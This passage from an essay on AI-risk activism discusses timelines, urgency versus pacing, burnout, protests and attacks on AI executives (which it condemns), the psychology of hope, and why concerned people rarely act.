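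In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US argues that most changes in people's timelines should not change their plans, and that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if every small change matters. Timelines here are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches or passes human ability across most tasks. The example partly supports this argument. If news lowers the chance of having more than three years from 80 to 50 per cent, the slower project stays well ahead. A drop from 25 to 15 per cent reverses the order, but the two options then differ by only half a percentage point, so she would lose little by sticking to her plan. A drop from 80 to 5 per cent would be worth knowing about.

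In the model, she gets only one try. She might instead be able to run a quick campaign every year, making three attempts if she has more than three years and one if she doesn't. Three independent attempts have a 5.9 per cent chance of at least one success, and the slower project would then be better only if the chance of having more than three years exceeded about 33 per cent.

It also leaves out other possibilities. She could split her time, and a quick campaign might recruit people for the slower project or make legislators tired of hearing from her. The organisation might do some good before it is three years old. Either project could also postpone the deadline, for instance by winning a temporary pause. And a movement with many members doesn't have to choose, since some can run quick campaigns while others build organisations.

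### Reasons to hurry

Campaigners who rush because of a false alarm lose some years, some money and perhaps their reputation. But if the alarm is justified and they wait too long, nobody can make up for the delay.

Safety work also has to finish well before the danger arrives, because researchers need to develop a method, others need to test it, and companies need to adopt it before they train the first system that could take over. One person in the field wrote online that people should perhaps all be more frantic, and wanted some half-finished solutions to be discussed now. Rough work may be worth more than careful work if the careful work would come too late.

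Political attention also fades. Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, pause or shut down dangerous systems. If a campaign takes three years to get going, legislators may have moved on by then. A quick campaign could therefore be worth much more than 2 per cent in the month after an incident, and much less a year later.

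Calm behaviour can also mislead other people. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. If AI researchers warn of extinction and then go back to planning their holidays, outsiders may reasonably conclude that the researchers don't mean it.

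Guido Reichstadter, a protester who stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in 2025, said, "We are in an emergency. Let us act as if this emergency is real." The smoke experiment somewhat supports his argument, but anyone in that room could see the smoke, whereas experts disagree about whether AI is an emergency. People who already doubt that it is may take visible panic as a sign of poor judgement.

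### Reasons to keep a steady pace

The PauseAI US organiser thinks many activists mistake a sense of urgency for seriousness. They get frustrated with protests, which take a lot of cooperation and start small. They would rather believe in a viral video that changes many minds within days, because they could make it by themselves. The organiser prefers a strategy that takes about three to six years, with some benefits along the way. Colleagues have said this means not taking the problem seriously enough.

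A reader asked whether that meant nobody should work on the possibility that AI arrives very soon. The organiser doubted that people in a panic were doing any such work, and said that if nothing could succeed within three years, they would do better to start something that takes longer. This answer is right but incomplete, because a quick campaign with a 2 per cent chance of success still has some value. Part of the disagreement is therefore about numbers that neither side knows.

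The other question is whether feeling rushed leads people to make worse choices. In 2012 Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir published experiments in which people played a quiz game with either plenty of time or very little. Some could borrow seconds from later rounds, at interest. Players who were short of time borrowed more than those with plenty, and did worse than equally rushed players who could not borrow.

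A campaigner who gives up sleep and friends to get more done this month is borrowing from later years in a similar way. But the players knew how many rounds they had. Borrowing makes more sense when the later rounds might never come, so the experiment is evidence against haste only for people who are likely to need those years.

Campaigners who expect the struggle to end soon may not pace themselves for a longer one. The organiser describes people who think they only have to hold on for three years, after which they will have either won or died. Some are so exhausted that they start to see an upside to dying. Anyone who has reached that point needs help from a doctor or someone close to them, whether or not the forecast is right.

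Other movements have the same problem. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed American human-rights activists for a 2015 study of burnout, and found that the activists' organisations often discouraged them from looking after themselves. Even someone who cares only about results has reason to avoid burnout. A person who works 70 hours a week but burns out and stops after a year works fewer total hours than one who works 40 hours a week for two years.

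### Living by one's timelines

Someone who accepts all this about campaigning may still wonder whether to live differently. *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) quotes a post arguing that work on AI risk now requires "only a sense of self-preservation", and asks readers whether they believe this and what living by it looks like.

None of the three people who replied had changed much. One tried to make charitable decisions with short timelines in mind but otherwise needed to stay sane and get through the day. A university teacher would carry on with his family and a job he loved, and could go to his parents' four houses in a Swedish forest if the worst happened. The third thought that "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years. His reason, which concerns jobs rather than extinction, was that even if AI could do nearly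 all remote jobs in six to eight years, most of the workforce might keep their jobs for another 5 to 20 years.

Sarah gives a fuller defense of carrying on as normal. She recommends working in the Fast World and living in the Slow World. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward with them to decades of marriage, because being happy for them involves doing so. If someone she loves dies, she wants to feel the loss of many years together, without a countdown in the back of her mind.

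Sarah also thinks the Fast World makes people arrogant. They start to pity a student choosing a computer science degree, or a commuter hurrying to work, as if watching a swimmer who can't see the tsunami coming. That pity would be embarrassing if the forecast turned out to be wrong, and Sarah doesn't want to feel it even if the forecast is right. Believing that time is short can also lead to bad decisions about money, sex and drink, and it makes people overlook opportunities that take years to develop.

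Sarah admits that her approach is a form of denial. She wants to "delude" herself as thoroughly as she can, which is risky for someone who also has to judge the evidence at work. A less drastic approach would give her most of the benefits. A person who sees a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe before she finishes a degree still has a 70 per cent chance of using it. A degree that was clearly worth starting at 100 per cent will usually be worth starting at 70. Sarah can likewise be happy for an engaged couple, since they will probably have decades together.

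If Sarah put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent, she would have to make bigger changes to be consistent. She would have good reason to see her parents this summer rather than next, and to think hard before starting a long degree for the sake of the salary. People who say they expect catastrophe within three years and change nothing may be compartmentalising, as Sarah does, or they may not believe their own prediction.

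### When a deadline passes

People tend to remember public deadlines, even when the person who set them was only giving odds. In January 2025 Time reported that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei both thought AI could outsmart humans by 2026. Whether they were right depends on what counts as outsmarting. In November 2026 Wang described coding as nearly solved, but thought AI still lacked specialised know-how and experience of experiments in many fields.

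*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast published in 2025, has its date in the title. *How I hope the EA community will respond*, a post written for the effective altruism movement, complains that this date has since slipped to 2028 and then 2029, and that the Metaculus date moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The post accepts moving a date once, but treats repeated moves as a reason to rethink the whole forecast. A member of the *AI 2027* team has explained online that it was a scenario, set in a year that seemed plausible and roughly the most likely, and that the team had said so clearly.

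The predicted date of superintelligence can keep moving back without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. Her median forecast is then a wait of about three years, and if it hasn't arrived a year later, her forecast will be the same. By her own estimate, though, there is a 33 per cent chance that five years will pass without it, and an 11 per cent chance that ten will. If either happened, other people would have good reason to trust her less.

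False alarms can lead to more deaths when a real danger comes. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A tornado warning expires within the hour, so people soon learn whether it was right.

Hinton's deadline will be much harder to check. If Congress has done nothing by the autumn of 2027 and AI has caused no disaster, he could still be right that the chance to control AI has gone, but many people will probably count his warning as a false alarm. Campaigners could reduce this risk by tying a deadline to an event instead of a date, for example by demanding safeguards before any company lets AI systems design their successors without human approval.

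### Emergency powers

Urgency can also do harm when it persuades governments to act. An essay in New Humanist argues that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that this may happen with AI even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. In the essay's view, good laws are publicly debated, open to challenge, limited in scope and easy to reverse. People who believe that superintelligence could soon kill everyone will be tempted to do without most of these safeguards.

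The essay describes early signs of the problem in Britain and the United States, where governments set up AI safety institutes without an act of Parliament or Congress. These institutes can only make recommendations so far, but according to the essay, their influence will probably grow. The essay describes the European Union's AI Act as much more democratic, because elected representatives voted for it and it concentrates on high-risk uses. But the Act requires only periodic reviews and has no sunset clauses, which would end its rules on a fixed date unless legislators renewed them.

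The Patriot Act is a well-known precedent for the worry. President George W. Bush signed the act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had set 16 of its provisions to expire, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Sunset clauses force legislators to reconsider a law, but don't guarantee that they will give up the powers in it.

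That precedent is also a reason to act early. Congress passed the Patriot Act after a catastrophe, when few members wanted to be seen hesitating. If AI causes a serious disaster before legislators have agreed on any rules, they may grant far wider powers than they would have considered before it. The proposals of September 2026 were ordinary bills, which members could debate and amend. Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is sweeping, since it would prohibit superintelligence and create a new cabinet-level agency. But its pause on other advanced development would last only until federal safety rules were in place.

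### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, then 45, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began their own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi gave the same reason as Reichstadter in a statement posted as *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, saying that "we are in an emergency".

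Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives, and left a letter asking for a meeting. Trazzi, by contrast, asked DeepMind to halt development if its competitors did the same, which would have hurt the company less than stopping alone.

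Trazzi fainted and stopped fasting within about a week, on the advice of two doctors. The other two were still fasting in mid-September, when a reporter watched them encourage each other over a video call. Reichstadter told Sheremet the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. By then the company had not publicly responded.

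A hunger strike suits a short deadline because the striker can't wait years for an answer. It also shows sincerity in a way that a petition can't. But it risks the striker's life for a demand that Anthropic can't fully meet, since the company could stop only its own work. Reichstadter had used the method before, fasting for 14 days in 2022 to get the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

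### Threats and attacks since then

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. He had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break in while carrying kerosene, according to SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

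He has pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. The federal charges carry up to 20 and 10 years in prison respectively, according to 444's *Molotov-koktéllal támadt az OpenAI vezetőjének otthonára egy texasi férfi* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Reuters. His lawyers have asked for mental-health diversion, in which a court orders treatment instead of a trial. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

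The suspect had written online about human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he posted "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" on PauseAI's public chat server the previous December. A moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. He wrote about AI with urgency, but many people have read and repeated similar warnings without hurting anyone, and no court has yet ruled on his guilt, motives or state of mind.

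PauseAI condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and banned the man after the attack. It said he had joined the server about two years earlier, had posted 34 messages and had no other role in the group. PauseAI argued that people with legitimate concerns need peaceful ways to express them, because otherwise more of them may act alone and without support. That is plausible, but this man did have access to a peaceful group.

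Altman called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and "quite valid", and asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics, according to The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*. Campaigners can take that request seriously without dropping their forecasts, because warning that a technology may kill people is different from calling particular employees murderers.

San Francisco police have also responded to several threats against Anthropic and OpenAI staff, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026). Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. In another case that month,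 a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft.

Not all of these threats come from fear of extinction, and some may not be serious. In December 2026 South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would blow up the company's headquarters. He was apparently joking after its answers frustrated him, according to *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal. A count of threats is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe the end is near.

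Believing that time is short wouldn't justify violence. Killing an AI executive is wrong, and it would leave the company's engineers, computers and competitors in place. Meeting Hinton's deadline requires members of Congress to agree to new safeguards within about a year, and they are less likely to listen to a movement they associate with firebombs.

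## Hope: what it is and whether it leads to action

To hope for something, a person has to want it and think it possible, but need not think it likely. In climate research, people who feel hopeful about taking action tend to do more, while those whose hope rests on doubting the problem tend to do less. Experiments that try to make people more hopeful have had little effect on what they do. There is hardly any research on hopeful messages about AI risk.

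### Two people, the same odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) sets out philosophers' standard account of hope. In J. P. Day's 1969 version, a person hopes for something if she wishes for it and thinks it has some probability, however small. The account rules out hoping for what is impossible or certain, such as tomorrow coming after today.

Suppose Ines and Karl equally want an international treaty that would stop companies from building superintelligence, and both think it has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Ines hopes for the treaty, but Karl despairs of it. On the standard account of hope they should be in the same state, so it seems to leave something out.

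Luc Bovens proposed in 1999 that hope also involves mental imaging. Ines pictures the signing ceremony and the calmer years after it. But Karl may picture the ceremony just as vividly and feel worse for it, so imaging alone doesn't distinguish them. In his variant, Andrew Chignell avoids this problem by considering what each of them attends to. Ines tends to think of the treaty as something that could happen and Karl thinks of it as something that probably won't, though both descriptions fit a 10 per cent chance.

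Ariel Meirav pointed instead to a person's attitude toward whatever the outcome depends on outside their control. On this view, the difference is that Ines thinks well of the governments that would have to agree, and Karl doesn't. This fits many political hopes, but it doesn't easily explain a lottery player, who can hope to win without thinking well of luck. People living under an unjust government also sometimes hope for reforms that only that government can grant.

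Adrienne Martin argues that the difference lies in how people treat the odds. Ines thinks a one-in-ten chance is good enough to justify making plans and daydreaming about success, and she counts her wish for the treaty as a reason to do both. Karl accepts the same odds but doesn't think they justify the trouble. Critics reply that people sometimes keep hoping without this kind of approval. For example, a man may still hope that his ex-wife will come back even though he thinks he ought to stop.

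Philosophers have not settled on any of these proposals, and some defend a refined version of the standard account. Meirav's and Martin's proposals suggest different ways to help Karl, neither of which requires him to raise his estimate. Following Meirav, someone could show him that governments have kept difficult agreements before. Following Martin, someone could ask him whether a one in ten chance is worth an evening a week.

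### Optimism, wishful thinking and radical hope

An optimist thinks the outcome she wants is more likely than not, or at least more likely than other people judge from the evidence. Ines is hopeful about the treaty without being optimistic. She already accepts that it will probably fail, so someone who tells her to be realistic for that reason isn't telling her anything new.

If Ines raised her estimate to 40 per cent because 10 was too painful to live with, that would be wishful thinking. Arthur Schopenhauer thought hope tends to do this by making what we want seem probable. Philip Pettit's account of hope comes close to recommending it. He thinks a hopeful person acts as if the outcome had a good chance, without really believing it, much as a cautious person acts as if a feared outcome had a good chance. Martin objects that hopeful people usually take the odds as they are and find them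 good enough to try.

A woman described online by a friend expects very powerful AI very soon and sees a high chance of catastrophe. She stays calm and keeps working by telling herself "we will win". On Pettit's account, that can be hope, provided she still keeps the real odds in mind when she makes plans. A campaigner who plans as if a treaty were nearly certain may neglect a weaker law that would help if the treaty failed.

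Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about hope for a good that one cannot yet describe. His example is Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people in what is now Montana. When the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved to a reservation, they lost the hunting and warfare on which their idea of a good life depended. Plenty Coups kept hoping that something good would emerge, although he could not say what.

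This kind of hope might suit someone like Jurkovic, who expects superintelligence to end ordinary life even if everyone survives. But it is hard to work towards a good that nobody can describe, or to notice if it isn't coming. Plenty Coups had some guidance from a boyhood dream, which his elders took as advice to learn by listening to others.

### Hopeful people and climate action

The psychologist Maria Ojala studied hope about climate change among young people in Sweden. *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* describes the sources of hope she found. Some participants trusted others, such as researchers or politicians, to help. Some accepted that the problem was serious but also noticed encouraging trends, and some had faith in what they and other people could do. Ojala called hope from these sources constructive, and found that people with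 more of it behaved in more environmentally friendly ways. Participants who were hopeful because they thought climate change was not very serious did less for the environment.

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included personal habits, talking about the subject, political action and support for policies. Across the 39 studies that measured people's hope, the average correlation with engagement was 0.18, so hope accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in engagement. The correlation depended heavily on what people were hopeful about.

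| What people felt hopeful about | Studies | Average correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A goal or a solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change not being serious, or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

The purely correlational studies all measured hope and engagement at a single time, so they can't show which came first. Hope may lead people to act, but it may also result from acting. Thompson and colleagues spent a year following young British people who had already started activism or volunteering. The participants became more hopeful in the first six months. In Polish interviews for *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, people were most hopeful when they talked about protests, and climate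 summits disheartened them.

A sense of efficacy could also produce both hope and action. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed once the researchers adjusted for efficacy. If that is generally true, a campaigner who raises people's hopes without giving them anything useful to do will achieve little.

Experiments test more directly whether hope leads to action, and they give weaker support for the idea. Geiger and colleagues found 33 attempts to raise hope, mostly through short messages. On average, these increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who received one above about 53 per cent of the comparison group. The most common approach, telling people that society can solve the problem, had an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

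One reason may be that the messages raised hope by only 0.31 standard deviations. But once the researchers excluded one extreme result, the messages that raised hope most were not the ones that raised engagement most.

Longer experiences looked far more promising. A training programme for environmental educators and a climate simulation game had an average effect of 0.49. But both studies only compared participants before and after, with no control group, so some of the change may have come from people guessing what the organisers wanted to hear.

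Hope can also be something people practise. In *Active Hope*, Joanna Macy and Chris Johnstone describe it as "something we do rather than have", a phrase that *The hope wheel* quotes for teachers of climate change. Macy and Johnstone ask people to look clearly at the situation, decide what they would like to happen and take a step towards it. People can do this even when they feel hopeless, so the low correlation between hopeful feelings and action is not a strong argument against the method.

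### A test of fearful and hopeful articles about AI

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna Roniger ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned participants to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

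The frightening article raised readers' estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of its readers rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. Feelings of hope also don't seem to explain the hopeful article's slight lead. Its readers were more likely to think that regulation would be effective, and they found the article more credible than readers of the frightening one did.

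The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Support was higher among people who felt afraid while reading and lower among those who felt hopeful, which would make sense if the hopeful readers had concluded that existing safety work was going well. But Roniger, like the British researchers who linked anger to action, randomised only the messages, so the results don't show that the feelings themselves changed people's support.

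Roniger wrote all the articles herself, one for each tone, so some other difference between them could have affected the results. She accepts this and would like to see her findings validated. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and her dissertation was unpublished when she described it.

### Hoping for cures and hoping to avoid disaster

People who say they are hopeful about AI may hope for its benefits, such as a cure for cancer, or hope that humanity will avoid the dangers it brings. Hope for the benefits could lead someone to want faster development, while hope of avoiding the dangers assumes they exist and so gives a reason to work on safety.

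Surveys mostly record hopes for AI's benefits. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), researchers asked 330 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and grouped the answers into themes. The most common hopes were better social services, such as medical care (74 mentions), and help with repetitive tasks (65). None of the seven themes of hope was that people would keep AI under control, although 49 answers expressed a fear that they wouldn't.

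Hope for AI's benefits doesn't necessarily make people oppose safety measures. Suppose that at the present pace AI will produce a cure for a disease in eight years, with a 20 per cent risk that a catastrophe comes first. Slowing down would delay the cure by two years and halve the risk. A patient who can expect to live another 12 years would improve her chance of a cure from 80 to 90 per cent if development slowed. A patient with nine years left hopes for the same cure but would lose his chance of it, so he would benefit from keeping the present pace.

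Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether good news about AI weakens support for regulating it. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental costs or neither. Reading about the benefits raised people's rating of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and their support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points.

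According to the abstract, good news also lowered support for regulation. But the 4-point fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even in a one-sided test, and the regulation was environmental. Hearing that AI can save energy may make people want more AI without making them think it is safe.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) measured trust. In the first of its two German experiments, 862 people read about a medical chatbot, and those whose article stressed progress trusted AI more than those whose article stressed risk. Nobody read a neutral version, so it is unclear whether stressing progress raised trust or stressing risk lowered it. Trusting a chatbot's medical answers is also different from trusting its makers to control superintelligence.

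Trust in the companies developing AI probably matters more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of regulation, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive. Both groups could hope to avoid disaster, but only those relying on the government need new laws for that hope to come true.

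Exaggerated promises may not inspire much hope. Engagious also tested an optimistic script on its conservative and liberal focus groups. Many participants did not believe the script's claims that AI would bring rapid gains in health, food production and the economy, or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Participants did support specific safety rules, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but some liberals expected companies to break the rules, and some conservative men thought nothing would make China comply.

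### *The AI Doc* and the "apocaloptimist"

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is an attempt to live with fear and hope together. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for an earlier film, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. It was an official selection of the 2026 Sundance Film Festival (Murray, 2026, *The AI Doc*) and reached cinemas in late March. The invented word "apocaloptimist" joins "apocalypse" and "optimism" (Defacto Film Reviews, *The AI Doc*).

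Roher was becoming a father and wanted to know what kind of world his son would live in. *The AI Doc* (DiCristino, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the people Roher interviewed for his film, though DiCristino admits not knowing who most of them were. The fullest account of the film is *Movie Review*, by thezvi, a blogger who considers extinction a serious danger.

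In that account, Roher first hears from people who think AI may kill everyone, and panics. He then openly looks for a way to feel optimistic. Technology enthusiasts tell him that people have always feared new inventions and that inventions have always made life better. Other guests dampen his optimism by talking about deepfakes, inequality and lost jobs. Roher later questions the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk agreed to take part but was too busy, and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

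Roher asks his guests whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky says he won't in present circumstances, and Amodei says people should do what they would have done anyway. The enthusiasts think there has never been a better time to be born. Near the end, Roher seems about to close with hopeful shots of babies, but then urges viewers to call their legislators and press for an international treaty. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, describes the aim as a narrow path between letting AI develop freely and giving up its benefits by shutting it down.

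Thezvi describes the middle of the film as "a quest to stop freaking out". That is the start of wishful thinking, because Roher is looking for a belief that will calm him. By the end, his position is closer to hope. He asks viewers to act because the outcome is still open, which they can accept whatever odds they give, so "apocaloptimist" is a slightly misleading name for his position. The position is also an old one. Seneca compared hope and fear to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him, and Descartes thought each always comes with the other.

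People on opposite sides of the AI debate, including a MIRI employee and a leading advocate of faster AI development, praised the film. The writer Aella was angry that its optimists gave no arguments. Thezvi thinks they have none, but the economist Robin Hanson said there are better arguments against existential risk than the ones in the film. If Hanson is right, viewers saw a weak case for calm even though the film gave them the strongest case for fear.

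Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found more anxiety than technical rigour in the film, and little new. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gave it four stars out of five and called it "delightful, if cloying". The cartoonist Chatfield (2026) stated his objection in his title, *Apocaloptimism & Why We Should Probably Stop Letting Billionaires Grade Their Own Homework*. Roher did keep his interviews with the chief executives friendly, and thezvi defends this, arguing that Roher lacked the expertise to press them.

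The economist Tyler Cowen disputed the film's hopeful ending because he expects the national security establishment to make the final decisions. Thezvi replied, "not with that attitude". Confidence alone won't give viewers influence, but they can lobby the elected politicians to whom officials answer. Nobody seems to have measured whether people called a legislator after seeing the film.

### Why the distant future offers more fears than hopes

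Hanson has also offered a general explanation for gloom about AI. He argues that a good outcome often needs many things to go well, while a bad one may need only one thing to go wrong. People's hopes and fears about their own tomorrow are about equal, but when they think about the whole world over the next 50 years, they can combine far more people, technologies and institutions into something worrying. People who know more can find more to worry about, including abstract worries that they can't turn into a concrete story. Hanson considers fear of AI close to the most extreme example.

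If a good outcome needs five things to go right, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance, the outcome has a 95 per cent chance. If it needs 100 such things, its chance falls to 37 per cent. The fear would then be justified, because the good outcome really would be unlikely. To show that people are too afraid, Hanson needs the number of disasters they can imagine to grow faster than the probability of disaster. That is plausible, because many imagined disasters overlap and many would require several safeguards to fail at once. If three independent safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, all three will fail together only once in a thousand times.

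*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* partly fits his claim. Its 330 participants named 12 common fears and seven common hopes, mentioning fears 493 times and hopes 284 times. But to test the explanation, researchers would have to ask the same people about next week and about 2076, and see whether the gap between fears and hopes was wider for 2076.

One reader replied to Hanson that the trillion-dollar race to build AI rests entirely on hopes, which seem to have crowded out the fears. In the current version of his post, Hanson accepts that investment reveals great hopes, but says that most published writing is about fears. Both can be right, because people invest when they expect to profit and write when they are worried. The investment shows that investors hope AI will make money, but it is weak evidence of whether they expect anyone to control it. Another reader objected that the Hugging Face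 incident was not abstract, and that people had predicted it.

### When hope makes people complacent

Climate campaigners use "hopium" to mean hope that soothes people into doing nothing. Geiger and colleagues found little sign that hope in general has this effect. The clearest exception was hope based on denying the problem. Messages saying that conditions could stay as they are if people act also did worse than other hopeful messages, but the researchers compared them with warnings of severe damage, which may just have been unusually effective.

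Denial is harder to identify in views about AI risk than in views about climate change. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, so someone who feels hopeful because she doubts it has made a mistake. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is close or would be dangerous. A person who has studied the arguments and feels calm because she finds them weak isn't in denial, and if she is right, her lack of action does no harm. She would be complacent if she had looked only for arguments that reassured her.

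Optimism can also remove the reason to help. Suppose one woman thinks a safety law has a 90 per cent chance of passing whether or not people campaign for it. Another thinks it has a 10 per cent chance without a campaign and 15 per cent with one. The second woman is much less optimistic, but she has more reason to join the campaign. People are most likely to be complacent when they expect a good outcome without their help.

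Hope can similarly weaken pressure when people leave the problem to someone else. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* describes climate scientists whose hope came from noticing specific changes, and others who wished for change without saying how it might happen. A person who relies on AI companies to keep her safe can apply the same distinction by asking which tests they have promised to run and who outside the companies checks the results. If nobody does, she has good reason to press for outside checks while still hoping that the companies succeed.

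## From concern to action

Far more people believe that AI could destroy humanity than do anything about it. Many who don't act have more pressing worries, doubt that writing a letter would make a difference, or can't see what they are supposed to do. Campaigners disagree about whether to reach these people by talking about jobs and children or by speaking plainly about extinction.

### Why people who believe the warning do nothing

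*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The following September, Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings and several chief executives agreed that the pace of AI development should slow, but according to the article, "nothing happened" afterwards.

That is an exaggeration. The article's main evidence is a London march of about 300 people in February, months before the warnings. In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days, as Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. But most people who believed the warnings took no measurable action.

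Opposition to regulation does not explain the gap between concern and action. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first.

One obstacle to action is competition from other concerns. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 61 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about health care. Gallup asked about 16 subjects but not AI, so it is unclear where AI would have ranked. But a person who dreads both superintelligence and a hospital bill due this month will probably deal with the bill first.

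Another obstacle is that one person's effort makes so little difference. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group often do nothing for a goal they all share, because each of them benefits whether or not they help. Suppose a woman guesses that her letter has a one in ten million chance of getting a safety law passed, and that the law would lower by one percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The letter then lowers her own risk of death by one in a billion. But it does the same for some 340 million other Americans, so on average it saves about a third of a life. The numbers are invented, but they show how a letter can do almost nothing to protect its writer and still be well worth writing for other people's sake.

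An organiser at PauseAI US made a similar point online, writing that averting the danger will take many people each doing a small part, and that it is delusional to look for a way to fix it single-handedly.

It is also unclear what the small part should be. Someone who fears superintelligence can stop using chatbots, but the companies would hardly notice. She would give up something useful, since 85 per cent of chatbot users in YouGov's October 2025 survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

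Many people don't trust AI developers or political leaders to act on their behalf. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. In the October AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to Fortune. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. People who distrust the government may want a law as much as others do, but expect less from asking for one.

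Finally, people may hold back because they doubt that others will join them. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. The first will riot alone, the second will join once one other person has started, the third once two have, and so on, until everyone is rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the riot stops with a single rioter, although the crowd's views are almost the same. By this reasoning, a country could have no march even if many of its people would join one that was large enough.

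People also underestimate how willing others are to act. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these people, 69 per cent were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but on average they guessed that 43 per cent would be. But correcting such guesses doesn't always make people more likely to act. Before a 2016 protest march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many others planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed.

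### Shared identity, anger at injustice and group efficacy

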